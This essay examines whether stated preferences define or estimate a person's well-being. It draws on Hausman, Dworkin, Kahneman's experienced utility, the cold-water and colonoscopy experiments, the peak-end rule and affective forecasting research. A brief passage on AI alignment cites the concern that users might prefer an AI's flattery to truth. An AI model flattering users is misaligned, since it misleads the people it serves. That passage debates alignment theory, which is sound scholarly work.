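# Stated preferences: do they define what is good for a person, or estimate it?

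## What does it mean for a preference to define a person's good, or to estimate it?

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher. Economists, doctors and software companies use people's preferences to judge what would be good for them, and often learn these preferences by asking, in surveys, on consent forms or in product tests. The answers can be read in two ways. A person's preference may be what makes the preferred outcome better for them, or it may be their estimate of which outcome is better, which is usually decent but could be wrong.

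Philosophers and welfare economists (economists who study which policies leave people better off) argued over these readings long before anyone could build a statistical model of one person's tastes. Now that such models exist, the dispute has a practical side. A more accurate model could in principle improve on a preference that is only an estimate, but it is hard to see what the model would improve if the preference defines the person's good.

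"Good for a person" here means what philosophers call well-being or welfare, which is how well a life goes for the one living it. Well-being is a broader concept than happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* allows that a plant's life might be good for the plant, though calling a plant happy would stretch the language too far.

### Choice, preference and stated preference

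"Prefer" has several meanings in ordinary English, and Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four of them. Someone who prefers yellow roses to red ones may simply enjoy them more. A politician who prefers one health policy to another judges it superior, regardless of what she enjoys. An employer who gives preference to some applicants favours them, without necessarily liking them more or thinking them better. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which to bring. Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that economists mostly mean, and should mean, a judgment like the politician's that ranks alternatives by everything the person considers relevant. Such a ranking takes more thought than a comparison of enjoyments and leaves more room for mistakes.

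A choice is an action, whereas a preference in Hausman's sense is a state of mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not followed him that far. The distinction is worth keeping because many choices also depend on beliefs. Which degree a student picks depends on where she thinks it will lead, so the choice alone does not show what she wants. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery.

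We can learn about preferences of that kind only by asking. A stated preference is what a person says they would choose or would rather have. The answer can be treated as behaviour, like buying or voting, or as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. Either way, the statement can differ from the preference, because people misunderstand questions or say what sounds respectable. So a stated preference is always evidence of what the person prefers. The dispute is about whether that preference defines the person's good or estimates it.

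### The constitutive view and the evidential view

On the constitutive view, a person's preferences, or some improved version of them, make an outcome good for that person. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) explains that a preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, and that this makes the person better off. The person need not feel anything as a result. A novelist who wants her book to find readers abroad gets what she wants if it does, even if she never hears about it. This view conflicts with mental-state theories, on which a person's good consists in experiences such as pleasure, and with objective-list theories, on which things like health and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them.

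Hardly anyone holds that every passing preference defines a person's good. Fumagalli's defence covers only informed preferences, the ones people can form with accurate information and considered judgment. This is still a constitutive view, because the informed preferences define what is good for the person.

On the evidential view, preferences are fallible evidence of what is good for a person. The good itself is something else, or the theory leaves it undefined. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, proposed this view to rescue cost-benefit analysis, which compares policies by what people would pay for their effects. They think it obvious that welfare is not preference satisfaction, since people prefer many things for other people's sake, and false beliefs can lead even a selfish person to prefer what is worse for her. But they argue that economists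 can do without a definition of welfare. When people are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them.

In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch uses the example of a woman with an arsenic-laced drink to set out the conditions under which a choice is evidence of what is good for the chooser. She needs true beliefs about her options. If she does not know what arsenic is, her drinking it is no evidence that the drink is good for her. She also needs to be a competent judge of what serves her well-being, which someone in an emotional crisis may not be. Finally, her choice has to aim at her own well-being. It does not if she knowingly drinks the arsenic because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions contains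 the same poison. Choices also fail as evidence in more ordinary cases, such as when a smoker who knows she would be better off quitting carries on out of weakness of will, or when a mildly hungry person gives her sandwich to a famished stranger.

Griffin (2012), in *Against the taste model*, describes the two views as a "perception model", on which people desire things because they are valuable, and a "taste model", on which things are valuable because people desire them. People can misperceive what is valuable on the perception model, but on the taste model nothing has value before it is desired, so there is no prior value for them to be wrong about.

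The two views disagree about whether someone who has all the relevant facts, reasons carefully and always gives the same answer could still be wrong about which of two outcomes is better for her. On the evidential view she could be, but on the constitutive view she could not be once her preference meets the theory's standard of information and reasoning.

Both sides can agree that a woman who unknowingly drinks arsenic has made a mistake, and a defender of informed preferences will explain the mistake by what she would have preferred had she known. The views can disagree about someone who is well informed. Suppose a pianist knows that she would enjoy her life more as an accountant, has no doubts about the evidence, and still steadily prefers the life of a pianist for herself. If her informed preference defines her good, the pianist's life is better for her despite the lost enjoyment. She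 is wrong about this if her good consists in enjoyment. The evidential view does not settle which life is better for her, but it allows that she may be mistaken.

The sandwich case raises a different problem. The giver knows she will stay hungry, and her wish to give the food away may be steady, yet it seems odd to conclude that hunger is better for her. A constitutive theory therefore needs a way to set aside preferences that are not about the person's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from cases like this that it does not seem possible to tie preference tightly to both choice and welfare, because people choose partly out of concern for others, for justice or for tradition.

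### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists have their own version of the split, which began when the meaning of "utility" changed. Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, understood utility in terms of pleasure and pain, and nineteenth-century economists kept that usage. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. Preference then became the basic concept, and utility became a number representing a person's preference ordering.

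Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, gave separate names to two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and economists infer it from those choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while the person lives through it.

Their example, which they credit to Paul Romer, is a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters in his kitchen. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and his gasp and the quick jerk of his hand show that it hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten, so he does not expect the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

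Experience takes time, so Kahneman and colleagues divide it further. Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels, which researchers can measure through immediate reports or bodily signs like the gasp. Total utility is the sum of those moments over a whole episode. It is a normative notion, which an observer computes from the record of moments by explicit rules, without asking the person for an overall judgment. Remembered utility is the person's own judgment of the episode when looking back. Predicted utility is how the person expects an outcome to feel. The shock lowers the instant utility of the patient's breakfast and therefore its total utility, but no memory of it survives to inform his prediction, so he reaches for either toaster even though his reasoning may be sound.

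Economists had two standard reasons for leaving out experienced utility. One was that private feelings can't be observed or measured. The other was that measuring them is unnecessary, because rational people who want to enjoy themselves will choose whatever they enjoy most, so their choices are already evidence of what they enjoy. These reasons are in tension, because if feelings can't be measured, no one can check whether choices track them. The claim that people maximise utility then becomes an assumption that no observation could count against.

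Kahneman and colleagues reject both reasons. They point out that psychologists have long measured the loudness of a noise and the felt temperature of a limb, which are as subjective as pain. The amnesic patient is an extreme case of something they also found in the choices of people with normal memories. In one experiment, most participants chose to repeat the longer of two painful immersions in cold water.

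The toaster example shows that a person's actual preferences can fail to track his experience. It does not refute the informed version of the constitutive view, because the patient lacks a relevant fact. If he were told about the shock, he would presumably prefer the toaster on the right. The two views would disagree only if he understood and believed what he was told but remained indifferent. Kahneman and colleagues also do not claim that a person's good consists in pleasure. They write that their analysis applies to situations in which a separate value judgment has made experience a relevant standard. A measurement of pain can show that a choice led to more pain than the alternative, but calling the choice a mistake about the person's good also requires that value judgment.

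### Accuracy and authority

Suppose the patient, fully informed, insists on the left-hand toaster. One reason to let him have it is that he may know something about his own interests that others do not, so his word deserves weight because it tends to be accurate. A different reason is that the decision may be his to make, which gives his word authority even if he is wrong. These reasons are easy to confuse because in most ordinary situations both are reasons to leave people alone.

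The legal philosopher Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), asked why anyone should respect a decision they believe to be bad for the person who makes it. A popular answer, which he named the evidentiary view, is that each person generally knows their own interests best, so a firm rule against interference serves people's well-being better in the long run than deciding case by case whether to interfere. Dworkin found this unconvincing because respect for autonomy also covers decisions that the person accepts are against their own interests. Many smokers think they would be better off if they stopped, and others still let them smoke. Someone may refuse treatment he knows he needs because he believes that other patients need it more. The reason for deferring to these people cannot be that their choices accurately show what is good for them, because they agree that the choices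 are bad for them.

Dworkin preferred what he called the integrity view, which holds that the right to decide protects a person's capacity to shape their life around their own values. This view would explain why American law lets a Jehovah's Witness refuse a life-saving blood transfusion and a patient choose an early death over the amputation of his legs.

Kahneman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from economics. They say their experiments weaken the claim that others should leave people alone because people generally know what is good for them. They do not endorse paternalism, however. They think a sounder case against interference appeals to the value of freedom and to the risk that those with coercive power will abuse it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a paper about the people who rate the outputs of AI systems, distinguishes evidence, which gives others a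 reason to believe something because of what a person says, from authority, which gives them a reason to act because of who the person is.

Stated preferences can have authority even on the evidential view, and their accuracy can matter even on the constitutive one. Someone can regard preferences as rough estimates of well-being and still hold that people have the final say over their own lives. Someone who thinks that informed preferences define a person's good might be willing to override what that person says today for the sake of what she would prefer if she knew more.

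### What a better prediction would change

If a model predicts better than the person does, much depends on what it predicts. A model trained on years of the amnesic patient's mornings would learn his indifference between the toasters and forecast his choices about as well as possible. But it would contain no information about the shock unless someone also supplied data on his gasps.

On a constitutive view based on actual preferences, a forecast of a person's good is wrong if it contradicts what she prefers. If the view is based on informed preferences instead, her good depends on what she would want after learning the facts and thinking them over. A model might predict that better than she can, and its forecast would then be stronger evidence of her informed preference than her present statement. But if she learns the facts, thinks them over and still disagrees, the forecast is wrong, because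 her informed preference is the only standard on this view.

On the evidential view, a person's stated preference is one measure of her good among others, and a more accurate measure deserves more trust. Hersch argues that the view never gave preferences a special place. To check when people are good judges of their own interests, Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. The same platitudes can also support using life-satisfaction surveys or life expectancy figures, and when those measures conflict with people's choices, the evidential view does not determine which to follow. A model's forecast would face the same difficulty. To show that it is more accurate about a person's good, the model's builders would need some measure of that good to compare it with, and a theory that does not specify what the good is cannot supply one.

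Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values, has the same ambiguity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls a group of views "preferentist", including the view that a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. *Positive Alignment* (2026) objects that preferences and well-being often diverge, since users might prefer flattery to truth, or quick answers to real understanding. The objection works against actual preferences, but a defender of informed preferences could reply that few people would want the flattery once they recognised it.

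Who should have the authority to choose is a separate question. In *Liberal AI* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein presents John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek as defending free choice on the ground that people know best what is good for them. He proposes AI "Choice Engines" that would correct for missing information and bias while leaving people free to choose. *Brave New Nudge*, the Cosmos Institute's reply, notes that if free choice rests on people's knowledge, a system that knows better weakens their claim to choose for themselves. It then turns to another argument in Mill, that people develop judgment only by exercising it. A buyer who accepts a Choice Engine's recommendation may well end up with a better car, but if the system did all the weighing, she gets no practice in working out what she wants from a car, however good the recommendation is.

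## What is experienced utility, and do choices maximise it?

A person's choices maximise experienced utility if the person always picks the available option that will feel best overall. To check this, a researcher needs to score the whole experience without relying on what the person later chooses. In 1997, Kahneman and colleagues built such a score from moment-by-moment ratings of pleasure and pain, and used it to argue that people with ordinary memories sometimes choose the more painful of two experiences.

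### Adding up the moments

The theory starts from a utility profile, which gives a person's instant utility at each point in an episode. A patient who rates her pain every minute during a medical procedure produces a rough utility profile. Instant utility has a natural zero, where the person feels neither good nor bad. Kahneman and colleagues compare it to the point at which water feels neither hot nor cold.

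Profiles can be joined end to end. Suppose a patient has two colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a flexible camera tube, on different days, one lasting 20 minutes and the other 30. Joining their profiles gives a single 50-minute profile. The days in between can be left out because the theory has no discounting, so an hour at a given level of pain counts the same whenever it happens. Most economists think a rational person may care less about later outcomes than earlier ones. Kahneman and colleagues answer that discounting makes sense for someone deciding now, but the total of an experience isn't measured from any particular date.

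Four axioms restrict how total utility can depend on the profile:

- Joining a stretch of neutral feeling to a profile leaves its total utility unchanged.
- Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers total utility (monotonicity in instant utility).
- Replacing one part of a joined profile with a part that has higher total utility improves the whole (monotonicity in total utility).
- Raising instant utility by the same amount, for the same length of time, in two profiles does not change which of them is better (cardinality).

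The axiom about neutral periods and the two monotonicity axioms hold, given a technical continuity condition, if and only if total utility ranks profiles by

$$\int v(u(t))\,dt$$

where $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, and $v$ is a function that never decreases and gives zero the value zero. The theorem needs $v$ because the ratings so far only put moments in order. A pain of 8 is worse than a pain of 4, but it may not be twice as bad. With cardinality in place of monotonicity in total utility, a second theorem removes $v$, and total utility ranks profiles by $\int u(t)\,dt$. This is the area under the curve of instant utility, with time below zero counting as negative. The economist Francis Edgeworth had sketched the same idea in 1881, when he imagined a perfect instrument that would continuously record the height of a person's pleasure.

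The proof first divides time into equal intervals. Monotonicity in total utility lets each interval be judged separately, since a better afternoon is an improvement whatever the morning felt like. A known theorem then implies that total utility is a sum with one term for each interval. The axiom about neutral periods gives every term the same form, because ten minutes of pain surrounded by neutral time is equally bad wherever it falls. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral. To eliminate $v$, consider a profile at level $x$ for its first half and zero for its second. By cardinality, adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ to either half must raise total utility equally, so $v(x+\varepsilon) - v(x) = v(\varepsilon)$. The only nondecreasing functions that satisfy this for every $x$ and $\varepsilon$ are linear.

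One objection is that experiences interact. Whether someone would get more out of a strenuous walk or a book this afternoon depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues accept this but think it counts only against adding up activities. Their theory adds up feelings. If tennis has tired her out, the walk will feel worse, and her profile will include that lower instant utility.

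In this theory, the order of moments doesn't matter, so a holiday that starts badly and ends well has the same total as one with the same moments in reverse. Because the total depends heavily on duration, an hour of pleasure outweighs ten hours of discomfort only if the pleasure is on average more than ten times as intense.

It also follows that adding a painful period to an experience can never raise its total utility. The argument needs only the axiom about neutral periods and monotonicity in instant utility. Adding 30 neutral seconds leaves total utility unchanged, and making those seconds painful cannot raise it. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call this principle temporal monotonicity and give it "the force of a logical principle".

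### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people follow this principle when they choose between painful experiences. Thirty-two male students at the University of California each put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way, but the student then kept his hand in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to about 15°C. Most students found this still painful, but less so. Half had the short trial first. They recorded their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. The students expected a third trial, and before it the experimenter asked which of the first two they would rather repeat.

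Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial. Of the 21 whose pain fell by two points or more during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose it, compared with only five of the 11 who felt little or no improvement. In a replication, 37 new participants did not have to rate their pain during the trials, and 24 of them (65%) still preferred the long trial, so the rating task does not explain the result.

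The 21 students whose pain fell reported an average pain of 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. If it fell steadily in between, it averaged 6.45 over the extra 30 seconds, adding about 194 point-seconds of pain (a point-second is one point on the scale for one second). The first minute contributed at most 510 point-seconds, assuming that pain never rose above its level at 60 seconds. The long trial therefore involved over a third more pain in total than the short one. But someone who judged each trial by the average of its worst pain and its final pain would rate the long one about a quarter less painful.

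| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Final moment | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Average of worst and final moments | 8.5 | 6.45 |
| Total pain in point-seconds | up to 510 | about 194 more than the short trial |

The calculation of total pain treats the ratings as evenly spaced, which the cardinality axiom allows. Temporal monotonicity doesn't need that assumption. The long trial was worse if its last 30 seconds were unpleasant, and on average the students rated them as clearly unpleasant.

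Interviews gave no sign that anyone wanted the extra pain. All the students took their hands out quickly once they were allowed to, and their relief was stronger after the short trial. However, most of them said afterwards, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. On average they judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of that knowledge when choosing. One student, after comparing the durations, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

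### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past episode roughly by the average of its most intense and final moments. Duration neglect is the related finding that an episode's length has little or no effect on the judgment. In an earlier study, Carol Varey and Kahneman showed people ratings of someone else's discomfort, made every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. People judged the sequence 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though it only added five more minutes of discomfort.

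The same pattern appeared when people judged their own experiences. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed participants short, plotless films, some pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and some unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. The peak-end average of participants' running ratings correlated with their later evaluations at .77 for pleasant films and .69 for unpleasant ones (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Once this average was taken into account, duration had almost no correlation with the evaluations.

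Charles Schreiber and Kahneman found the same pattern in choices between unpleasant sounds. When choosing which sound to hear again, participants preferred ten seconds of noise at 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66 decibels to the ten seconds at 78 alone. The pattern did not change over ten decisions, five of which were between a long sound and a short one.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman then studied patients having colonoscopies in a Toronto hospital. The patients rated their pain every minute and later gave an overall rating of the procedure. The overall rating correlated at .67 with the peak-end average and at only .03 with duration, although the procedures varied widely in length (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13). Doctors' judgments about whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken.

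These correlations do not show that changing the end of a procedure changes the memory of it. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes than the other patients (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale) and later remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9).

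The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves patients' memory of the procedure, but much weaker evidence that the better memory changes what they do years later. Over a median of about five years, 53% of the patients with the longer procedure came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors had found.

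### Replications and limits

The rule has held up fairly well as a description of memory, though the peak and the end may not be as special as the early papers suggested. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of .58 between the peak-end average and people's later evaluations. Duration had essentially no effect, but the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. Similarly, in the colonoscopy trial, average pain correlated with remembered discomfort at .56, compared with .44 for the worst moment and .33 for the last few minutes.

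It doesn't matter much which of these rules is right when asking whether choices maximise experienced utility. An average ignores duration, as the peak-end rule does, so adding pain can improve it too. If the students' pain had stayed at 8.5 for the whole first minute of the cold-water experiment, the extra 30 seconds would have lowered the average from 8.5 to about 7.8. The drop would be smaller if the pain built up slowly. In *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018), a study of a tiring mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much discomfort people remembered, but the total did not.

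In everyday life, people's overall ratings of how they feel seem to depend mostly on the average of their momentary feelings. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, asked 1,889 people in Germany and Poland how happy they felt, several times a day for four weeks. Average momentary happiness explained 46% of the variation in how strongly people later agreed that "In general, I feel happy". Adding their best and last moments raised this only to 48%. When participants estimated their average response over the four weeks, their best and last moments had no detectable effect of their own, although their best day or week did. Neubauer et al. (2020), in *How was your day?*, also found that end-of-day ratings largely agreed with the average of the day's momentary ratings, with small biases towards the worst and most recent negative feelings.

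These results are reassuring about memory, but they don't rule out duration neglect. Everyone in the four-week study was looking back on the same length of time, and when durations are equal, the average and the total rank experiences in the same order. Someone comparing two months of her life can therefore ignore duration without going wrong, but ignoring it can mislead her when one option lasts longer than the other. To avoid this problem, Kahneman and colleagues suggested asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. The result from Scharbert and colleagues gives some support to the question about average feeling, since it seems to reduce the influence of single moments.

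The peak-end rule may not apply to small pleasures. An earlier study had found that children given a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum were less satisfied than children given only the chocolate. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, ran three similar experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97 and did not find this effect. In one experiment, people given a Mars bar rated their satisfaction at 5.72 out of 7, and people given a Mars bar and then a lollipop rated it at 5.76. The participants rated the gift without eating it, so the experiment has little bearing on how people remember pleasure or pain that lasts for minutes.

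The rule also weakens over time. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarises evidence that the peak and end predict evaluations best soon after an event. Between three and seven weeks later, people begin to rely more on what they know about events of that kind. A patient deciding whether to have another colonoscopy after five years may therefore be using a different sort of memory from the students, who chose within minutes.

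Kahneman and colleagues cautioned that their experiments used short episodes in which people were passive, and that none mixed pleasure with pain. They expected the assumption that people maximise experienced utility to be roughly right in many situations and badly wrong in others. They suspected addiction was one case where it fails, because people who don't regret their addiction may remember intense pleasures and mild pains while giving little weight to how much longer the pains lasted.

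### Is choosing the longer trial a mistake?

The students who chose the long trial chose more pain than they needed to. One argument that this was a mistake doesn't rely on any theory of what is good for people, such as the assumption that less pain is always better. Kahneman and colleagues report that when people see the pain profiles of a long and a short trial next to each other, they almost always choose the short one. Most people who judge such profiles one at a time follow the peak-end rule instead. So the preference for the long trial seems to depend on not noticing that it contains all the pain of the short trial plus more.

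If that is right, the students made a mistake by their own standards, because they wanted to repeat the less unpleasant trial and were wrong about which one that was. Someone who believes that informed preferences define a person's good can agree, as with the amnesic patient and his toasters, because better information would probably change the choice. Both errors come from memory, but people can also choose badly because they mispredict how new experiences will feel.

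There is less evidence for this argument than for the cold-water result. The side-by-side comparisons come from unpublished experiments with hypothetical profiles, and the 1997 paper gives no figures for them. In the cold-water paper, Kahneman and colleagues also say they do not believe that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would choose to keep his hand in the slowly warming water. This is very plausible, but they didn't offer anyone that choice.

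Kahneman and colleagues also raise a difficulty for their own view. Suppose one patient has been through both a standard procedure and a longer one with a gentler ending, and prefers to repeat the longer one. Another patient, who has only read a description of the two, refuses the extra pain. We usually think experience informs people better than a description does, which would favour the first patient's preference. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that there may be no straightforward answer to which preference should be authoritative.

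The first patient knows what the procedures felt like, which the second can only imagine. But the first patient's memory gives little weight to duration, so the description is a better source on which procedure involved more pain. If she cares only about pain, she should trust the description. She may also care about other things, in which case she could still prefer the longer procedure after learning that it involved more pain.

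One of those things might be the memory. A person has to live with the memory of a painful experience, perhaps for years, and might reasonably accept a little more pain in exchange for a better memory of it. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the students were not making this trade. Nothing the students said suggested that the memory was worth the extra pain, and they seem to have chosen the long trial because they remembered it as less unpleasant. They were judging the pain from memories that were misleading.

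This reply explains why the students chose as they did, but it doesn't show that a better memory has no value. The theory of total utility can count some of that value. For example, Kahneman and colleagues treat a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of slides and stories as a single outcome extended over time. Unpleasant memories could count in the same way, as moments of discomfort long after the original pain. A complete profile of the long trial would then include every later moment at which remembering it felt less bad. It is hard to believe these moments would add up to much for 30 seconds of cold water.

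For a colonoscopy they might, and the patient may also benefit in ways unrelated to how she feels. If a better memory makes her more willing to come back for screening, a longer and more painful procedure could save her life. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, accepts that such benefits count in favour of extending procedures, but argues that doctors should not extend them without telling patients. Most patients would want to know about additional pain that has no immediate medical benefit. Nobody has tested whether the memory still improves when patients know. Armitage relies on the randomised trial for the claim that patients come back more often, but that result was significant only after adjustment.

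The colonoscopy case shows why Kahneman and colleagues required a separate value judgment before treating experience as the standard. Kahneman later changed his mind about that standard. The value judgment is harder to make than it looks, partly because the measure has to capture everything the person feels. A patient rating her pain may also be frightened, hopeful or curious about what the doctor will find, and a pain scale leaves all of this out. If one procedure hurts more but frightens her less, we can't tell from the pain ratings alone which felt worse.

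The episode also has to be independent of the rest of her life, so that it would add the same amount to any life. Few episodes are like this. A painful examination can affect how she feels about hospitals, whether she goes to the next appointment and what she dreads in the meantime. Researchers can include these effects by measuring a longer period, but some effects will usually fall outside it unless it covers her whole life. The axioms make it possible to add up the feelings in two profiles, but they don't guarantee that the profiles include every feeling the choice will affect.

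The cold-water experiment comes close to meeting both conditions. The two trials shared their first 60 seconds, so the long trial could have been the better experience only if the students felt some pleasure that the scale missed, during the extra 30 seconds or afterwards, and it was enough to outweigh the added pain. In interviews, the students reported no such pleasure, and their relief afterwards was greater for the short trial. It is reasonable to conclude that these students failed to maximise experienced utility. Applying the same test to a choice between two careers or two cities would require a record of feelings over many years, including for the option the person did not take.

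## Can an algorithm predict what a person will enjoy better than that person can?

The students in the cold-water experiment had been through both trials before they chose. But people more often choose between things they haven't tried, such as two films or two jobs, and have to predict how each will feel. Psychologists call such a prediction an affective forecast. It can be wrong on any theory of what is good for a person, because it is a claim about a future feeling, which the person may later find to be different. So an algorithm that forecasts enjoyment more accurately than the person does would be useful on both the constitutive and the evidential view, at least when enjoyment is what the person wants from the choice.

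### How well people forecast their own feelings

People are good at predicting whether something will feel good or bad. When they err, they usually overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, according to the Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2022). In one study it describes, patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted that their quality of life a year after the operation would be about 25 points higher on a 100-point scale, but it rose by only 15.

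Another study compared the moods of healthy people and of patients on dialysis, a treatment in which a machine filters the blood. On a scale from -2 to 2, the patients averaged 0.7 and the healthy people 0.8. The healthy people thought they would average -0.4 if they were on dialysis, and the patients thought they would average 1.2 if they were healthy. Both groups expected a much larger difference in mood than the study found.

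One explanation is that people who imagine a change focus on it and forget the rest of life. David Schkade and Kahneman found that people in California and in the American Midwest were equally satisfied with their lives, at about 2.8 on a scale from -5 to 5, yet people in both places expected Californians to score about 0.6 higher. Californians liked their weather more, but weather made little difference to their overall satisfaction. A second explanation, which seems to matter more for illness, is that people don't foresee how well they will adapt. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, describe earlier work in which exercises that drew attention to adaptation made people's forecasts less extreme, while exercises that drew attention to the rest of life had little effect.

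Some of the measured error may come from how people use the rating scales. After their transplants, the kidney patients remembered their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had rated it at the time. Their memories may have been wrong, or they may have started using the scale differently, in which case 15 points understates how much the operation helped. Similarly, a dialysis patient might call a day good that a healthy person would call mediocre. The Happier Lives Institute thinks such shifts are probably not a serious problem, but if they are, people's forecasts are better than these studies suggest.

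Forecasts are also better for some features of a feeling than for others. Americans predicted very accurately how intensely they would feel about the September 11 attacks, even when predicting seven years ahead. In a study of an exam and a presidential election, people predicted the intensity of their feelings fairly well but overestimated how often they would have them. A student who fails an exam may feel as bad as she expected whenever she thinks about it, but think about it less often than she expected. For events that seem unimportant or far away, people tend instead to underestimate their reactions. In *Surprisingness and Occupational Engagement Influence Affective Forecasting in Career-Relevant Contexts*, participants with little engagement in an occupation underestimated how happy a video would make them.

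The evidence is mixed on whether people's experience of everyday pleasures makes them easier to predict. Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, had 73 people record on their phones what they ate over 14 days and how happy eating made them. Their forecasts differed significantly from what they reported in the moment. Forecasting errors can be fairly small, though. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people who made offers in an allocation task expected to rate their positive feelings at 7.05 if the other side accepted, and rated them at 6.35 when it did.

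All of these studies measure accuracy as the difference between the forecast and the feeling, which *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* describes as the usual method in this field. By that measure, someone who overestimates her enjoyment of every film by one star is a poor forecaster. But she will always pick the film she enjoys more, because her forecasts put the films in the right order. Someone else could be right on average and have no idea which of two films he will prefer. Choosing well depends mostly on the order, so the large literature on exaggerated forecasts of feeling is weaker evidence about bad choices than it seems.

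One study in the Happier Lives Institute's review bears on whether people rank their options correctly. University students who were about to be randomly assigned to a dormitory for three years predicted that its physical features would affect their happiness more than its social ones. But when researchers asked them directly, they said the social features mattered more. The buildings differed a lot and the social life less, which probably drew the students' attention to the buildings. If they had been free to choose, some might well have picked the wrong dormitory.

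### Borrowing a stranger's experience

If imagination is the problem, one remedy is to ask someone who has already had the experience. Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) describes two experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested this. In the first, women at a university predicted, on a scale from 1 to 100, how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. Some saw the man's photograph and a short profile that listed things like his height, hometown and favourite film. The others saw only the score that another woman had given her own date with him. The women who saw the score made forecasts 49% closer to how much they actually enjoyed the date.

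In the second experiment, each student wrote a story, which a fellow student would use to classify the writer as one of three personality types, the third clearly unflattering. Some students read descriptions of the types and then predicted how they would feel about being classified as the third. Others made the prediction after seeing only how another student had reacted to that classification, which reduced the forecasting error by 63%. People do not expect another person's reaction to be the better guide. After their dates in the first experiment, 84% of the women thought that a photograph and profile would help them more with the next man.

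The dating experiment included only 25 women, according to the abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* adds that there were eight men, and that each woman received the other kind of information after making her forecast, so all the women knew the same things before their dates. This makes the two groups comparable, but it also means every woman had seen the stranger's score before she met the man. If seeing a high score makes a date more enjoyable, the score would look like a better predictor than it is.

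The result also supports only a narrow conclusion, because the women made their own forecasts in both groups and only the information differed. The experiment shows that one stranger's reaction was more useful than a photograph and a list of favourites, which give little idea of what five minutes of conversation will be like. A woman who already knew the man might have predicted better than either group.

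Suppose that a person's enjoyment of something is $a + t$, where $a$ is how much people enjoy it on average and $t$ is how far she departs from that average. A stranger's enjoyment is $a + t'$, so if she uses the stranger's report as her forecast, she will be wrong by $t' - t$. If personal departures are independent and have variance $\tau^2$, this error has variance $2\tau^2$. The stranger's report is better than her own imagination whenever $2\tau^2$ is smaller than the variance of her imagination's error. In the passages that MindBlog quotes, Gilbert and colleagues likewise say that a stranger's report is better when people differ little and imagination errs a lot, and that nobody knows how often this is so in everyday life.

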